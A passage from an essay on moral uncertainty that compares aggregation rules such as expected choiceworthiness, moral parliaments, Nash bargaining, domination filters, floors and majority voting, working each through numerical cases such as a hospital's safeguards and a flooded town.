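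Gustafsson thinks every rule that avoids comparing scores across theories has this problem. Without such comparisons, the trustee can say only that the theories disagree about her choice and that one is slightly more credible, so it is hard to see what she could do except follow that one. This step seems sound, because with only two options each theory's scale has just one gap, and without a common unit there is nothing to compare it with. A permissive rule could allow both options, but it would then also allow the dominated plan.

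The reasoning also needs an assumption that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability: whether an option is appropriate does not depend on options that are no longer available. If the trustee should be bold when the argument favours P, then by symmetry she should also be bold when it favours Q, and being bold in both cases gives her the dominated plan.

A fixed exchange rate prevents this, even if the rate is arbitrary. Suppose one point on Q is worth k points on P. When the argument favours P, the bold option has the higher expected value only if 0.6 is more than 1.2k, so k must be below ½. When the argument favours Q, the bold option has the higher expected value only if k is above 2. No rate meets both conditions, so a trustee who keeps to one rate never follows the dominated plan.

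Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected value may still be the best approach, although he doubts that anyone can find a rate that isn't arbitrary. He adds that even a universal scale of moral value wouldn't help, because two versions of utilitarianism could agree about everything except that one assigns twice as much value to every difference. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favour either version, so the trustee would have to divide her credence between them arbitrarily.

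### Replies on behalf of the other rules

The trustee could choose a plan now and keep to it later, an approach called resolute choice. At the start, the best plan according to P is to be bold only if the argument favours P, and the best plan according to Q is to be bold only if the argument favours Q. Neither theory permits being bold in both situations, so a resolute version of My Favourite Theory avoids the dominated plan. Gustafsson objects that this approach requires the trustee to ignore new moral evidence, and that there is no good reason to give the moment of planning a special status.

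The objection about evidence is strong against this version of the rule. If the trustee adopts P's favourite plan and then reads a good argument for Q, she still does what P recommends. The objection is weaker against someone who plans to play safe, since she has already allowed for the argument and judged that a shift of 0.1 would be too small to justify the bold option.

Gustafsson rejects another way to save the Borda rule and normalised scores, which is to widen the set of options they compare. If the set includes every possible option, it is infinite, and total utilitarianism has no best or worst option from which to measure a range. He also rejects weighting possible options by how probable they once seemed, because what is conscientious now shouldn't depend on earlier probabilities.

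The wider set could instead contain the four plans in the table above. With equal credences, the Borda rule then gives the safe plan 2 points, each mixed plan 1.5 and the bold plan 1. Range normalisation also picks the safe plan. Gustafsson objects that this makes the verdict depend, once the argument has appeared, on options from the other situation, which the trustee can no longer reach.

This seems tolerable if the earlier options are used only to set the scales. A trustee who sets the scales once and keeps them is maximising expected value at a constant exchange rate, which is what Gustafsson ends up recommending. Her starting point is arbitrary, but by his argument any other source for the rate would be arbitrary too.

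One could also reply by questioning the 0.6 in the calculation. The truth of P doesn't causally affect which argument appears in the paper, so perhaps the trustee should keep the chance at 0.5 when she evaluates a plan assuming P. Philosophers call this imaging, in contrast to conditionalising, which gives 0.6. Imaging doesn't help My Favourite Theory here, because the bold plan's value on each theory falls further, to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.

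Gustafsson also shows that imaging leads to poor choices elsewhere. Suppose the argument will raise the trustee's credence in the theory it supports to 0.75. One option then scores 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, while the alternative scores 2 and 6. If points are comparable across the theories, choosing the first option is sensible, because its expected value is 4 and the alternative's is 3. With imaging, the plan of always choosing the first option is worth only 3 on each theory, while always choosing the alternative is worth 4. The trustee would have to reject a good plan because imaging does not account for strong arguments being more likely to support true theories.

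### How much to decide at once

Newberry and Ord say this creates a kind of dilemma for a person using a moral parliament. If the parliament considers each decision separately, it can choose a sequence that is worse according to every theory than another available sequence. Delegates who vote on one decision at a time can't concede a question that matters little to them in return for getting their way on one that matters more. Combining decisions reduces the problem. A single decision covering a whole life would eliminate it, but nobody could work out what the parliament would choose.

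The difficulty grows quickly, since three yes-or-no questions have 8 packages, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening the parliament for decisions where the moral stakes are not trivial and the options are fairly well defined. That is reasonable, but it leaves open which decisions to group together. The examples above suggest the following guide.

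| How the questions are related | What to do |
|---|---|
| Some theory's answer to one depends on the answer to another | Decide them together, or in sequence if one order suits every theory |
| The answers are independent, but the theories disagree about which question matters most | Decide them together if voting; separate decisions are safe if scores add up at a fixed exchange rate |
| Every theory gives the same answer to a question, whatever happens elsewhere | Settle that question first |
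| News that may change the credences will arrive before a later choice | Write a plan for each possible result before the news arrives |
| None of these applies | Decide them separately |

The hospital should decide the three safeguards together, but it could decide the trial's start date separately if the date doesn't affect how much each safeguard matters. It then needs a rule for choosing among the eight packages. A plurality vote would select the board alone, the top-ranked package under T1, which has 0.40 of the credence. Pairwise comparisons, the Borda rule or expected scores would be better. Brams and colleagues warn that ranking more than about eight combinations could become burdensome for voters, so three yes-or-no questions are a sensible number to bundle when people have to rank the combinations by hand.

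If there are too many questions that belong together to decide them all at once, the hospital can vote on them separately and then test the result. It should compare the winning package with its exact opposite, with each theory's favourite, and with packages that restore the answers each theory considers most important. Comparing "no safeguards" with "all three" would expose the mistake in both versions of the hospital case. These checks can miss a better package. Baharav and colleagues prove that checking whether any package would defeat the majority answers is computationally hard in general.

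Bundling also gives power to whoever puts the package together. In the separable version of the case, keeping all three safeguards scores 3 on every theory and keeping none scores 0. An official could add a pointless report that lowers the score by 1 on every theory, and the bundle would still score higher on every theory than having no safeguards. The hospital should therefore also compare any bundle with versions that each leave out one part.

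## Letting the theories bargain

The hospital lost all three safeguards because its delegates voted on each one without making deals. T1's and T2's delegates together have a majority. If they had agreed to vote for each other's safeguard, the hospital would have kept both the board and the interview, an outcome every theory ranks above having no safeguards. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a person could handle moral doubt by imagining such negotiations in a parliament, and he developed the idea with Toby Ord.

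### Voting as if a lottery will decide

Newberry and Ord call their lottery proportional chances voting, since each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The parliament they tentatively prefer works in three steps:

1. The delegates, whose numbers match the credences, negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise.
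2. Each delegate casts one vote on each motion, believing that the lottery will decide.
3. The person ignores the lottery and takes the option with the most votes.

Suppose theory P has 0.60 of the credence and theory Q has 0.40. Option A scores 10 on P and 0 on Q, B scores 0 on P and 10 on Q, and C scores 8 on both. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, P's delegates would vote for A, and Q's would have nothing to offer them. If they expect a lottery weighted by votes and make no deal, P's delegates expect a score of 6 and Q's expect 4. Both groups do better with C, so every delegate votes for it. Even a small minority has some bargaining power under the lottery, because each of its votes slightly lowers the chance that the majority's favourite wins.

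Newberry and Ord don't hold the lottery, because it would sometimes select an option that almost every delegate opposes. But without the lottery, the minority is protected only if the delegates reach a deal. If C scored only 5 on both theories, P's delegates would refuse it, since they expect 6 from the lottery. A would then win by 60 votes to 40, and Q's delegates would not get the 40 per cent chance of winning that they expected.

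The deception can also change what a deal delivers. If C scored 9 on P and 3 on Q, Q's delegates would not accept it outright, but the two groups could agree to cast 85 votes for C and 15 for B. That lottery is worth 7.65 on P and 4.05 on Q, which is better for both than no deal. But C then wins because it has the most votes, and Q gets 3 without the chance of B that made the deal acceptable. The deception wrongs nobody, since the delegates are imaginary, but it leaves the person without a clear reason to treat the result as a fair bargain, because the delegates agreed to a lottery rather than to C.

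Vote trading works best when the theories disagree about which question matters more. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and in common-sense morality, on which the choice about killing matters far more.

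| | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Tossing a separate coin for each question has an expected score of 0 on both theories. If the utilitarian delegates concede on the killing and the others concede on the money, the result scores 9 on both theories. The delegates can make this trade only if they consider both questions together, so the bundling dilemma matters for Newberry and Ord.

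### The Nash bargaining solution

Delegates can often choose between several deals that all of them would accept. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the result precise with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. It needs a disagreement point, which is the score each theory would get if the talks failed. The Nash bargaining solution is the option a with the highest value of

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

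Here u₁(a) is option a's score on the first theory, d₁ is the disagreement point's score on that theory, and p₁ is the credence in that theory. An option is ineligible if it scores below the disagreement point on any theory.

The exponents give more weight to theories with more credence. Suppose both theories get 0 at the disagreement point, and the choice is between an option that scores 8 on both and one that scores 9 on P and 5 on Q. With credences of 0.60 in P and 0.40 in Q, the products are 8 and about 7.1, so the first option wins. With credences of 0.90 and 0.10, the products are 8 and about 8.5, so the second wins.

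This method needs no exchange rate between theories. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten multiplies every option's product by the same amount, so the order stays the same. Splitting a theory into identical versions also changes nothing, because x^0.3 × x^0.2 = x^0.5. An option that every theory ranks below another can't win, since the other option has a larger gain on every theory.

The formula also favours even gains. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, and each extra point of gain adds less to a logarithm than the one before.

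In a wage dispute, the disagreement point might be a strike. Theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if their talks failed, and someone has to choose the point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates:

- the lowest score that any available option gets on each theory, or the lowest that any undominated option gets;
- the "random dictator" lottery, which gives each theory's favourite option a chance equal to the credence in that theory;
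- an outcome fixed in some other way, such as doing nothing.

They also count lotteries between options as options. If A and B are the only alternatives, and the disagreement point is the lowest score on each theory, the Nash solution is to choose A with a probability equal to the credence in P. Newberry and Ord's delegates expect the same lottery when they have made no deal.

### How the disagreement point changes the bargain

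A grant application that nobody would fund can determine which one wins. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Abdullah has to choose between four applications. One theory counts all sentient creatures and the other counts only humans. The table gives the theories equal credence and uses each theory's lowest score as the disagreement point, first among the undominated options (10 and 0), then among all four (−50 and 0).

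| Application | All species | Humans only | Product, undominated options | Product, all options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 | 24.5 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 | 6.7 | 24.2 |
| Painful research on rats | −50 | 0 | ruled out | 0 |

Abdullah funds the disease project on the first calculation but gives cash on the second. This is because the 5 points between cash and the disease project on the all-species theory look small when the research on rats is the standard of comparison. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommend ignoring dominated options when setting the disagreement point. That solves Abdullah's problem, but a terrible option could still move the point if one theory ranks it first, because it would then be undominated.

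The disagreement point can even lead to the option favoured by a theory with very little credence. Suppose P has 0.99 of the credence and Q has 0.01, and the only options are A (10 on P, 0 on Q) and B (0 on P, 10 on Q). If the disagreement point scores 0 on both theories, the solution is a lottery that gives A a 99 per cent chance. If it instead scores −2,000 on P and −1 on Q, the solution is B with certainty.

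- Product for A: 2,010^0.99 × 1^0.01 ≈ 1,863
- Product for B: 2,000^0.99 × 11^0.01 ≈ 1,899

B wins, and it also beats every lottery between the two options. On P, both options are so much better than disagreement that the difference between them hardly counts, which leaves P's delegates with little bargaining power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore describe the Nash approach as only somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than maximising expected choiceworthiness. It seems hard to defend letting a disaster that isn't among the person's options outweigh 99 per cent of her credence.

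### Giving each theory its own resources

Another way to fix the disagreement point is to divide up the person's resources. In Harry Lloyd's working paper, *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022), a donor is torn between a theory that favours global health charities and one that favours charities for the future. If her credences in them are 0.60 and 0.40, she could split her donations in the same proportions. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) builds on this idea by giving each theory's delegate a share of the person's resources equal to the credence in that theory. Delegates may spend their shares or trade with them. If they make no deal, each spends their share on their favourite cause. Credences affect the result only through these shares, because Kaczmarek and colleagues leave the exponents out of Nash's formula.

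Trade matters when the favourite causes undo each other. Suppose a donor is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which it is wrong. One delegate would fund fertility treatment and the other would fund contraception. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the scores are:

- Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
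- Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

An even split between fertility and contraception scores 0 on both theories, and giving everything to malaria nets scores 3 on both. The delegates therefore agree on the nets, which neither theory ranks first.

When a choice can't be split, each delegate gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in that delegate's theory, and the winner decides. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooding mine with 10 giraffes in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves some of each. On Peter Singer's view, a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and on Shelly Kagan's it counts a quarter as much.

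| | Singer | Kagan |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Equal chance of A or B | 15 | 7.5 |

Blocking neither shaft is better than the lottery on both views, so the delegates can agree on it without an exchange rate between the views. Expected choiceworthiness needs a rate, and its verdict depends on which one is used. If a giraffe's life is worth 1 on both views, blocking B averages 12.5 and blocking neither averages 12. If a canary's life is worth 1 on both, blocking A comes out best. Blocking neither comes out best only at a rate between these two.

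Sometimes no deal is possible. Suppose only a theory with 0.10 credence supports pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others. The tickets then imply a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The three therefore offer a second version, which selects whichever option is most likely to win, much as Newberry and Ord do, so nobody pushes the man.

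Ownership can also permit a weakly dominated choice. George could give his savings to charity or buy a car. Common-sense morality permits either, but on Singer's view, keeping the money is seriously wrong. The common-sense delegate has nothing to gain from a deal, so Kaczmarek and colleagues let George spend that delegate's share on the car. They count this as an advantage because it keeps morality from being too demanding. But giving everything is better on one theory and no worse on the other, as the vegetarian risotto was for Jane. Anyone who thought it inappropriate for Jane to order the foie gras should therefore object here too.

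Threats are a further problem. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* asks whether one moral view's delegates should be able to extort concessions from another's and, if not, how to formally prohibit it. Suppose P and Q each control half of a budget, and half the budget spent on either theory's favourite cause is worth 5 according to that theory and 0 according to the other. Q's delegate then threatens to spend Q's half on a project that is worth 4 according to Q but does 5 points of harm according to P. If the threat sets the disagreement point, that point is 0 for P and 4 for Q. The Nash solution divides the remaining 6 points equally, so P gets 3, Q gets 7, and Q's cause receives 70 per cent of the money, even though the threat has made Q no more credible. A person can prevent this by fixing the disagreement point at what each delegate would do without trying to influence the other.

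### A compromise worse than a coin toss

Bargaining can still select a bad compromise if the list of options leaves out lotteries. Suppose P and Q have equal credence and each gets 0 at the disagreement point.

| | P (0.5) | Q (0.5) | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without the coin toss, C wins at any credences short of certainty, because A has no gain on Q and B has none on P. Even a person with 0.99 credence in P would have to accept 4 points instead of 10. With the toss included, C loses, because the toss scores higher on both theories.

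Maximising expected choiceworthiness never selects C. If P has a weight of w after allowing for credence and the exchange rate, and Q has 1 − w, then A totals 10w and B totals 10 − 10w. One of these is always at least 5, while C's total is always 4. Newberry and Ord plot this with one theory's scores on each axis and a straight line joining A to B. No expected-value rule can recommend an option below the line, whatever the credences and exchange rate. They count this against such rules, because A and B are each "barely conscionable" on one theory, and a strong intuition favours something in between as more appropriate.

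But every point on that line is the expected result of some lottery between A and B, so any option below the line is worse, according to both theories, than some lottery. Newberry and Ord's preferred parliament would also reject C. Its delegates expect 5 from the lottery and have no reason to accept 4, so they would vote for A and B in equal numbers. If P had slightly more credence, A would win outright. The diagram therefore supports only parliaments whose delegates don't judge lotteries by their expected scores.

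The case for bargaining is better when C lies above the line. If C scored 6 on both theories, both groups of delegates would prefer it to the lottery whenever the credence in P was between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever the exchange rate. An expected-value rule would select C only if w, which depends on the exchange rate, was between 0.4 and 0.6.

One could still defend C at 4 because it avoids both A and B. After the coin toss, the person will have to do one of them, and that act may be unconscionable according to one of her theories. The natural reply is that the scores already allow for this. They come from each theory's own ranking of gambles, so a score of 5 for the toss means that the theory ranks an even chance of its worst option above the certainty of C.

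This reply works only for theories that rank gambles by their average result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that all the theories do, but acknowledge that some don't. Suppose that, according to Q, deliberately taking an even chance of violating someone's rights is nearly as bad as violating them, so the toss scores 2 instead of 5. Its Nash product is then √(5 × 2), or about 3.2, which is lower than C's 4. Before rejecting a compromise in favour of a lottery, a person should therefore check how each theory ranks the lottery itself. If both theories rank the toss above C, there is little reason to choose C.

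The toss also has a practical weakness. When the coin selects A, the person has learned nothing about ethics, and B and C are still available, so if she applies the Nash formula again, she will have to toss again. She can act on the result only if she treats the first toss as final.

### Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's assessment

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the Nash solution ranks a safe compromise and a gamble equally when their expected scores are the same. They describe James, who is unsure whether relieving poverty or helping animals does more good with his money. If he gives the two views equal credence and value is proportional to spending, the Nash approach can justify splitting his money evenly, but it ranks tossing a coin for the whole sum just as highly. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin. So even where the formula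 supports a split, it doesn't capture why the split appeals to people. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that their second version doesn't randomise.

Jenny's case illustrates the other main objection. Her delegates find the good trade only if they consider both questions together. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a person's options are the plans she is capable of deciding on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so she should let two people die and spend the money on reducing extinction risk. This rule is reasonable for two questions, but it is less clear how many a person can decide together.

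In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, the one that first gives every theory's scores the same spread. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which is better. The later conclusion seems fairer, because equalising the spread within each of Jenny's decisions produces two ties and misses the same trade.

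## Filters, floors, vetoes and the exclusion of theories

A person can add safeguards to whichever rule she chooses. The simplest is a domination filter, which removes every dominated option before she applies the rule. In the flood case, this filter removes z, the slower contractor, because every theory ranks y above it, so z can no longer win under any order of votes.

One pass through the list is enough to remove every dominated option. If x dominates y and y dominates z, then x also dominates z, so z is still dominated after y is removed. The filter can't empty a finite list, because any option that a theory ranks first is undominated.

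A similar filter works for theories that only sort options into permitted and forbidden. MacAskill and colleagues think there is an important objection to choosing an option that every theory forbids when all the theories permit the same alternative. A filter based on this idea would rule out releasing the hospital's records, since every theory forbids releasing them and permits keeping them. Susan could still split her vial between Anne and Charlotte, because no option is permissible on both of her views.

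### What a domination filter misses

The filter can compare only the options on the list. If the mayor's motion lists only w and z, w does not dominate z, and z wins by 0.60 to 0.40.

The filter also misses bad combinations. When the hospital votes on its three safeguards separately, at least one theory supports each answer, so the filter removes nothing and the hospital ends up with no safeguards. The filter would remove that result if the hospital applied it to all eight possible packages of safeguards. MacAskill and colleagues allow options to be whole plans of action, so the filter can apply to plans too, but ten yes-or-no questions already give more than half a million pairs of packages to compare.

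A theory with almost no credence can disable the filter. Suppose the mayor gives 0.001 credence to a view on which the town should keep builders employed for as long as possible. That view ranks z above y, so z is no longer dominated, and the vote order that previously selected z does so again.

She could relax the filter so that it removes an option whenever theories with a combined credence above 0.99 rank another option higher. A circle of such defeats could then remove every option, but only if there were more than 100 options. In a circle of n options, each theory's ranking can agree with at most n − 1 of the n comparisons, so the average support for the comparisons is at most (n − 1)/n. However, the relaxed filter ignores how much is at stake according to the dissenting theory. If the firefighting robot had 0.995 credence in utilitarianism, the relaxed filter would forbid it to save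 the collapsed person, however grave a wrong leaving him would be according to the deontological theory.

A unanimous ranking can be based on a shared mistake, such as the poor forecast in Szabo and Modgil's hospital example. A domination filter would have removed the patient's room from the list of options and made that mistake harder to correct.

### Floors under each theory

A floor removes catastrophic options. One version removes an option if it is catastrophic according to at least one theory, and another removes it only if it is catastrophic according to every theory. Take again the two equally credible theories, P and Q, for which every option is terrible. A scores 0 on P and −1000 on Q, B scores −1000 on P and 0 on Q, and C scores −100 on both.

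| Where the floor is | Options left if any theory can trigger it | Options left if it takes every theory |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | none | A and B |
| −500 | C | A, B and C |

A floor of −50 rules out every option if failing it on one theory is enough for exclusion, which is no use to someone who has to act. Requiring an option to fail on every theory rules out only C, the hedge, which may well be the right choice. This second rule excludes options that are fairly bad on every theory but allows one that is atrocious on a single theory.

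If a floor at −500 rules out any option that scores below it on any theory, only C remains. At equal credences, the floor changes nothing, because C also has the highest expected choiceworthiness. If P had 0.95 credence, A's expected score would be −50 and C's would still be −100, so the floor would override the choice of A. The person would accept a score 100 points lower on a theory she is almost sure of in exchange for one 900 points higher on a theory she doubts. That may be worth it to someone who cares especially about avoiding disasters, but the floor would still rule out A if her credence in Q were one in a million.

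Lowering the floor until something passes doesn't solve this. It always selects the option whose worst score on any theory is highest, a rule called maximin. Szabo and colleagues describe maximin as extremely vulnerable to fanaticism because it disregards credences. Their firefighting robot would enter the right room because −1,000 is better than −10,000, even if its credence in the deontological theory were negligible.

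A better version counts combined credence, for example by removing an option when theories with a total credence of at least 0.20 rate it catastrophic. If the floor instead counted only individual theories with a credence of at least 0.20, a person could exclude the rights-based theory (0.35) just by dividing it into two versions of 0.175 each.

Any floor also separates options whose scores are almost the same. With a floor at −50 that either theory can trigger, an option scoring −49 on both theories passes, but one scoring 100 on P and −51 on Q does not, even though it is 149 points better on P and only 2 points worse on Q. The verdict can therefore depend on exactly where the floor is set, and theories often don't specify that. A theory that only ranks options doesn't identify any of them as disastrous, and if a theory's scores have no natural zero, someone has to decide which score counts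 as disastrous. Each theory can have its own floor, though, so floors don't require an exchange rate between theories.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which studies collective consent, defines a comparison that could soften the floor. It assumes that each participant ranks the options and also approves some of them. One option then beats another if two things are true:

- every participant either approves the first option or ranks it at least as high as the second;
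- at least one participant disapproves of the second option, and either approves the first or ranks it higher.

Suppose a theory approves every option above its disaster line. With lines at −500, C beats A and B, as it would with an ordinary floor. With lines at −50, no option beats another, so all three remain, whereas an ordinary floor would leave none. When some option clears every theory's line, the comparison removes every option that doesn't. Otherwise, it still leaves at least one option. However, it treats all approved options alike, so z would survive if every theory approved the slower contractor. The mayor would still need a domination filter to remove z.

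### The last word on one subject

A person might defer to each theory on the subject where it seems most reliable, such as a rights-based theory on rights and utilitarianism on suffering. This can select a dominated option, for a reason the economist Amartya Sen found in politics. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he starts from the idea that society should let you have pink walls even if most people would prefer them white. He shows that even an extremely weak form of this freedom can conflict with respect for unanimous preferences.

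Sen's example, which Dietrich and List (2004) retell in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, concerns one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each may choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, Prude declines and Lewd reads it. Yet both would have preferred Prude to read it instead.

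Ethical theories can produce the same result. Suppose a medical researcher can (a) use patients' anonymised records without asking them, (b) do painful experiments on monkeys, or (c) drop the study.

| | Rights-based theory | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Best | c | a |
| Middle | a | b |
| Worst | b | c |

The choice between a and c is about privacy, so the rights-based theory settles it in favour of c. The choice between b and c is about whether the benefits outweigh the suffering, so utilitarianism settles it in favour of b. The researcher therefore experiments on monkeys (b), although both theories rank using the records (a) higher. Her credences make no difference, because each theory settles the choices in its own domain however little credence she gives it.

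Dietrich and List prove that this is a general problem. No rule can do all of the following when the questions are connected:

- accept every combination of complete and consistent judgments;
- always return consistent judgments;
- adopt every judgment that all the theories share;
- give each of two theories the last word on at least one question.

The questions are connected if, for any two of them, there is an answer p to the first and an answer q to the second that are each compatible with some set of other judgments but together contradict it. Suppose every theory accepts those other judgments, the theory that settles the first question accepts p, and the theory that settles the second accepts q. Each theory is consistent, but the rule has to accept p, q and everything the theories agree on, which is a contradiction. In the researcher's case, p is "c is better than a", q is "b is better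 than c", and the shared judgment is "a is better than b". The result also holds if the two theories have only vetoes, provided that the rule must answer every question.

Pooling people's probabilities instead of their yes-or-no judgments removes the contradiction in the doctrinal paradox, but Herzberg (2014) proves in *Respect for experts or respect for unanimity?* that the liberal paradox persists.

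One way out is to keep the last words and override unanimous judgments. Dietrich and List explain that this is defensible when the unanimity rests on unacceptable motives. For example, Prude wants to keep the book from Lewd, but what Lewd reads is arguably none of Prude's business. This defence is weak for ethical theories, because whether to experiment on monkeys is not a private matter for utilitarianism that a theory of rights should stay out of.

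One could instead treat the theories as experts. When a committee of human experts faces this conflict, Dietrich and List think the question is whether deferring to the experts or respecting unanimity is more likely to lead to the truth. A human expert can be reliable about carbon emissions but unreliable about their effects. But a theory can be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another only if the truth is a mixture of theories, and the researcher can give such a mixture its own credence.

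The conflict also disappears if one theory gives the same judgments as the other on the other's subject, or gives none there. Discussion may persuade people to defer to one another, but a researcher can't change what utilitarianism implies about privacy. Some theories do give no judgments on some subjects. If the rights-based theory implied nothing about experiments on animals, b would no longer be dominated, because only utilitarianism would rank a above it. But the rule may have to leave a question open if the theory meant to settle it gives no answer.

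Treating each theory as decisive on its own subject is also safe when the subjects are unrelated. Dietrich and List compare this to people living alone on separate islands, and think such cases are rare.

The most practical repair is to set aside a theory's last word when it conflicts with a unanimous judgment. If the researcher first filters out b, the rights-based theory ranks c above a, so she drops the study. That outcome is undominated, but utilitarianism ranks it last, and she would have to accept it even with 0.99 credence in utilitarianism. The repair therefore does not fix the main fault of last words.

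### Supermajorities and a theory to fall back on

Under a supermajority rule, a person keeps her current option unless another beats it with more than a set share of her credence. A high enough threshold prevents cycles, for the same reason as with the relaxed filter. With three options, the average support for the defeats in a cycle is at most two thirds, so they can't all exceed two thirds. In the flood case, only x's win over y, with 0.75 of the credence, passes that threshold, so the rule eliminates y but can't decide between w and x.

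The same threshold prevents the three votes that led from y to z. Every theory ranks y above z, so each can support at most two of the three steps between them, and the steps can't all have the support of more than two thirds of the credence. Longer chains need higher thresholds. For thirty votes, like those that raised the meat tax to 175 per cent, a threshold of 29/30 works for any credences. With the legislator's own three theories, requiring more than 0.75 is enough, because no two of them together have more than that.

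A supermajority threshold gives the current option an advantage it may not deserve. Suppose a farmer is 65% confident that the way she keeps her hens is a grave wrong and 35% confident that it is permissible. Under a two-thirds threshold, she should carry on. Legislatures may have reasons to make change difficult, such as stability, but a moral theory doesn't become more credible because the farmer already acts on it.

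When a rule leaves a choice open, a person can fall back on the theory in which she has the most credence. If that theory has a single favourite option, no other option dominates it. If it ranks two options equally, she should rule out either one that is worse than the other on some theory and better on none. Otherwise she could choose a dominated option, as Jane would by ordering the foie gras.

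Like My Favourite Theory, the fallback depends on how the mayor counts theories. In the flood case, dividing T1 into two equally credible versions changes the winner from w to x. She can prevent this by pooling the credence of theories that rank her plans the same way. But if the two versions disagree about some trivial extra option, they no longer share a ranking and the problem returns. A person who often uses the fallback also risks My Favourite Theory's failure over a series of choices.

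### Admitting only reputable theories

Admitting only respectable theories does not guarantee acceptable verdicts. Utilitarianism, the rights-based theory and the contractualist theory all have serious defenders, yet combining them produced every kind of failure described so far. Majority cycles and the doctrinal paradox depend on the pattern of the theories' disagreements, whatever the theories are about, so excluding a theory helps only if it changes that pattern.

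It can also make things worse. Suppose the mayor of the flooded town has 0.20 credence in egoism. She expects diverting the river to get her re-elected, so egoism happens to rank the plans in the same order as utilitarianism.

| | Ranking | Credence with egoism | Credence without egoism |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | w, x, y | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| T2 | x, y, w | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| T3 | y, w, x | 0.20 | 0.25 |
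| Egoism | w, x, y | 0.20 | 0 |

With egoism included, w beats x by 0.72 to 0.28 and y by 0.52 to 0.48, so there is no cycle. If the mayor decides that egoism is not worth considering and divides its credence among the other theories in proportion to their own, y beats w by 0.60 to 0.40 and the cycle returns. She should still base her credence in egoism on her evidence, but she can't expect that excluding worse theories will prevent cycles.

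Excluding T3 as well would end the cycle. T1 would then have 0.53 credence and T2 0.47, so T1 would win every vote in which they disagreed. The mayor would avoid the contradiction, but she would give utilitarianism complete control and ignore a quarter of her credence.

Exclusion makes most sense for theories with very little credence, since even one such theory can disable a domination filter or trigger a floor. It also reduces fanaticism. If the firefighting robot ignored every theory with less than 0.05 credence, the deontological theory would drop out and the robot would go left. But this creates another cliff edge, because a theory that might decide the verdict at 0.051 credence would be ignored at 0.049. Which theories fall below the cutoff also depends on how finely the robot divides them, so it should group similar theories before it excludes any.

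### Patterns that are safe for majority voting

The economist Duncan Black identified the best-known safe pattern, single-peaked rankings. Rankings are single-peaked if one can arrange the options from left to right so that each theory ranks a single option highest and ranks the others lower the further they lie from it in either direction. Suppose a government can respond to a massacre abroad by staying out, sending a limited force or sending a full one.

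| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| T1 (0.40) | full, limited, none |
| T2 (0.35) | none, limited, full |
| T3 (0.25) | limited, none, full |

With the options ordered as no force, limited force and full force, all three rankings are single-peaked. Limited force beats full force by 0.60 to 0.40 and no force by 0.65 to 0.35. Limited force therefore wins, although it is the favourite of the middle theory, T3, which has the least credence.

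Now suppose T2 ranks limited force last, because it would kill people without protecting anyone. T2 still ranks staying out first but now ranks full force second. Full force then beats limited force with 0.75, limited force beats staying out with 0.65, and staying out beats full force with 0.60. T2 is as respectable as before, but this one change in its ranking has created a cycle.

With three options and no ties, rankings are single-peaked exactly when there is an option that no theory ranks last. That option goes in the middle. In the first version of the example, no theory ranks limited force last. In the second, each option is ranked last by one theory, as in the flood case.

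Dietrich and List (2007), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, review other safe patterns. In the mirror image of Black's condition, which Ken-ichi Inada studied, each theory ranks one option last and ranks the others higher the further they lie from it. A doctor's choice between telling a patient everything, telling a half-truth and saying nothing would fit this pattern if every theory ranked the half-truth last. Sen found a more general condition that covers both patterns, though it has no equally simple interpretation.

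For yes-or-no judgments, the corresponding pattern is unidimensional alignment, which List (2002) introduced in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. Under this pattern, the theories rather than the options can be ordered so that, for each proposition, all the theories that accept it are on one side of all those that reject it.

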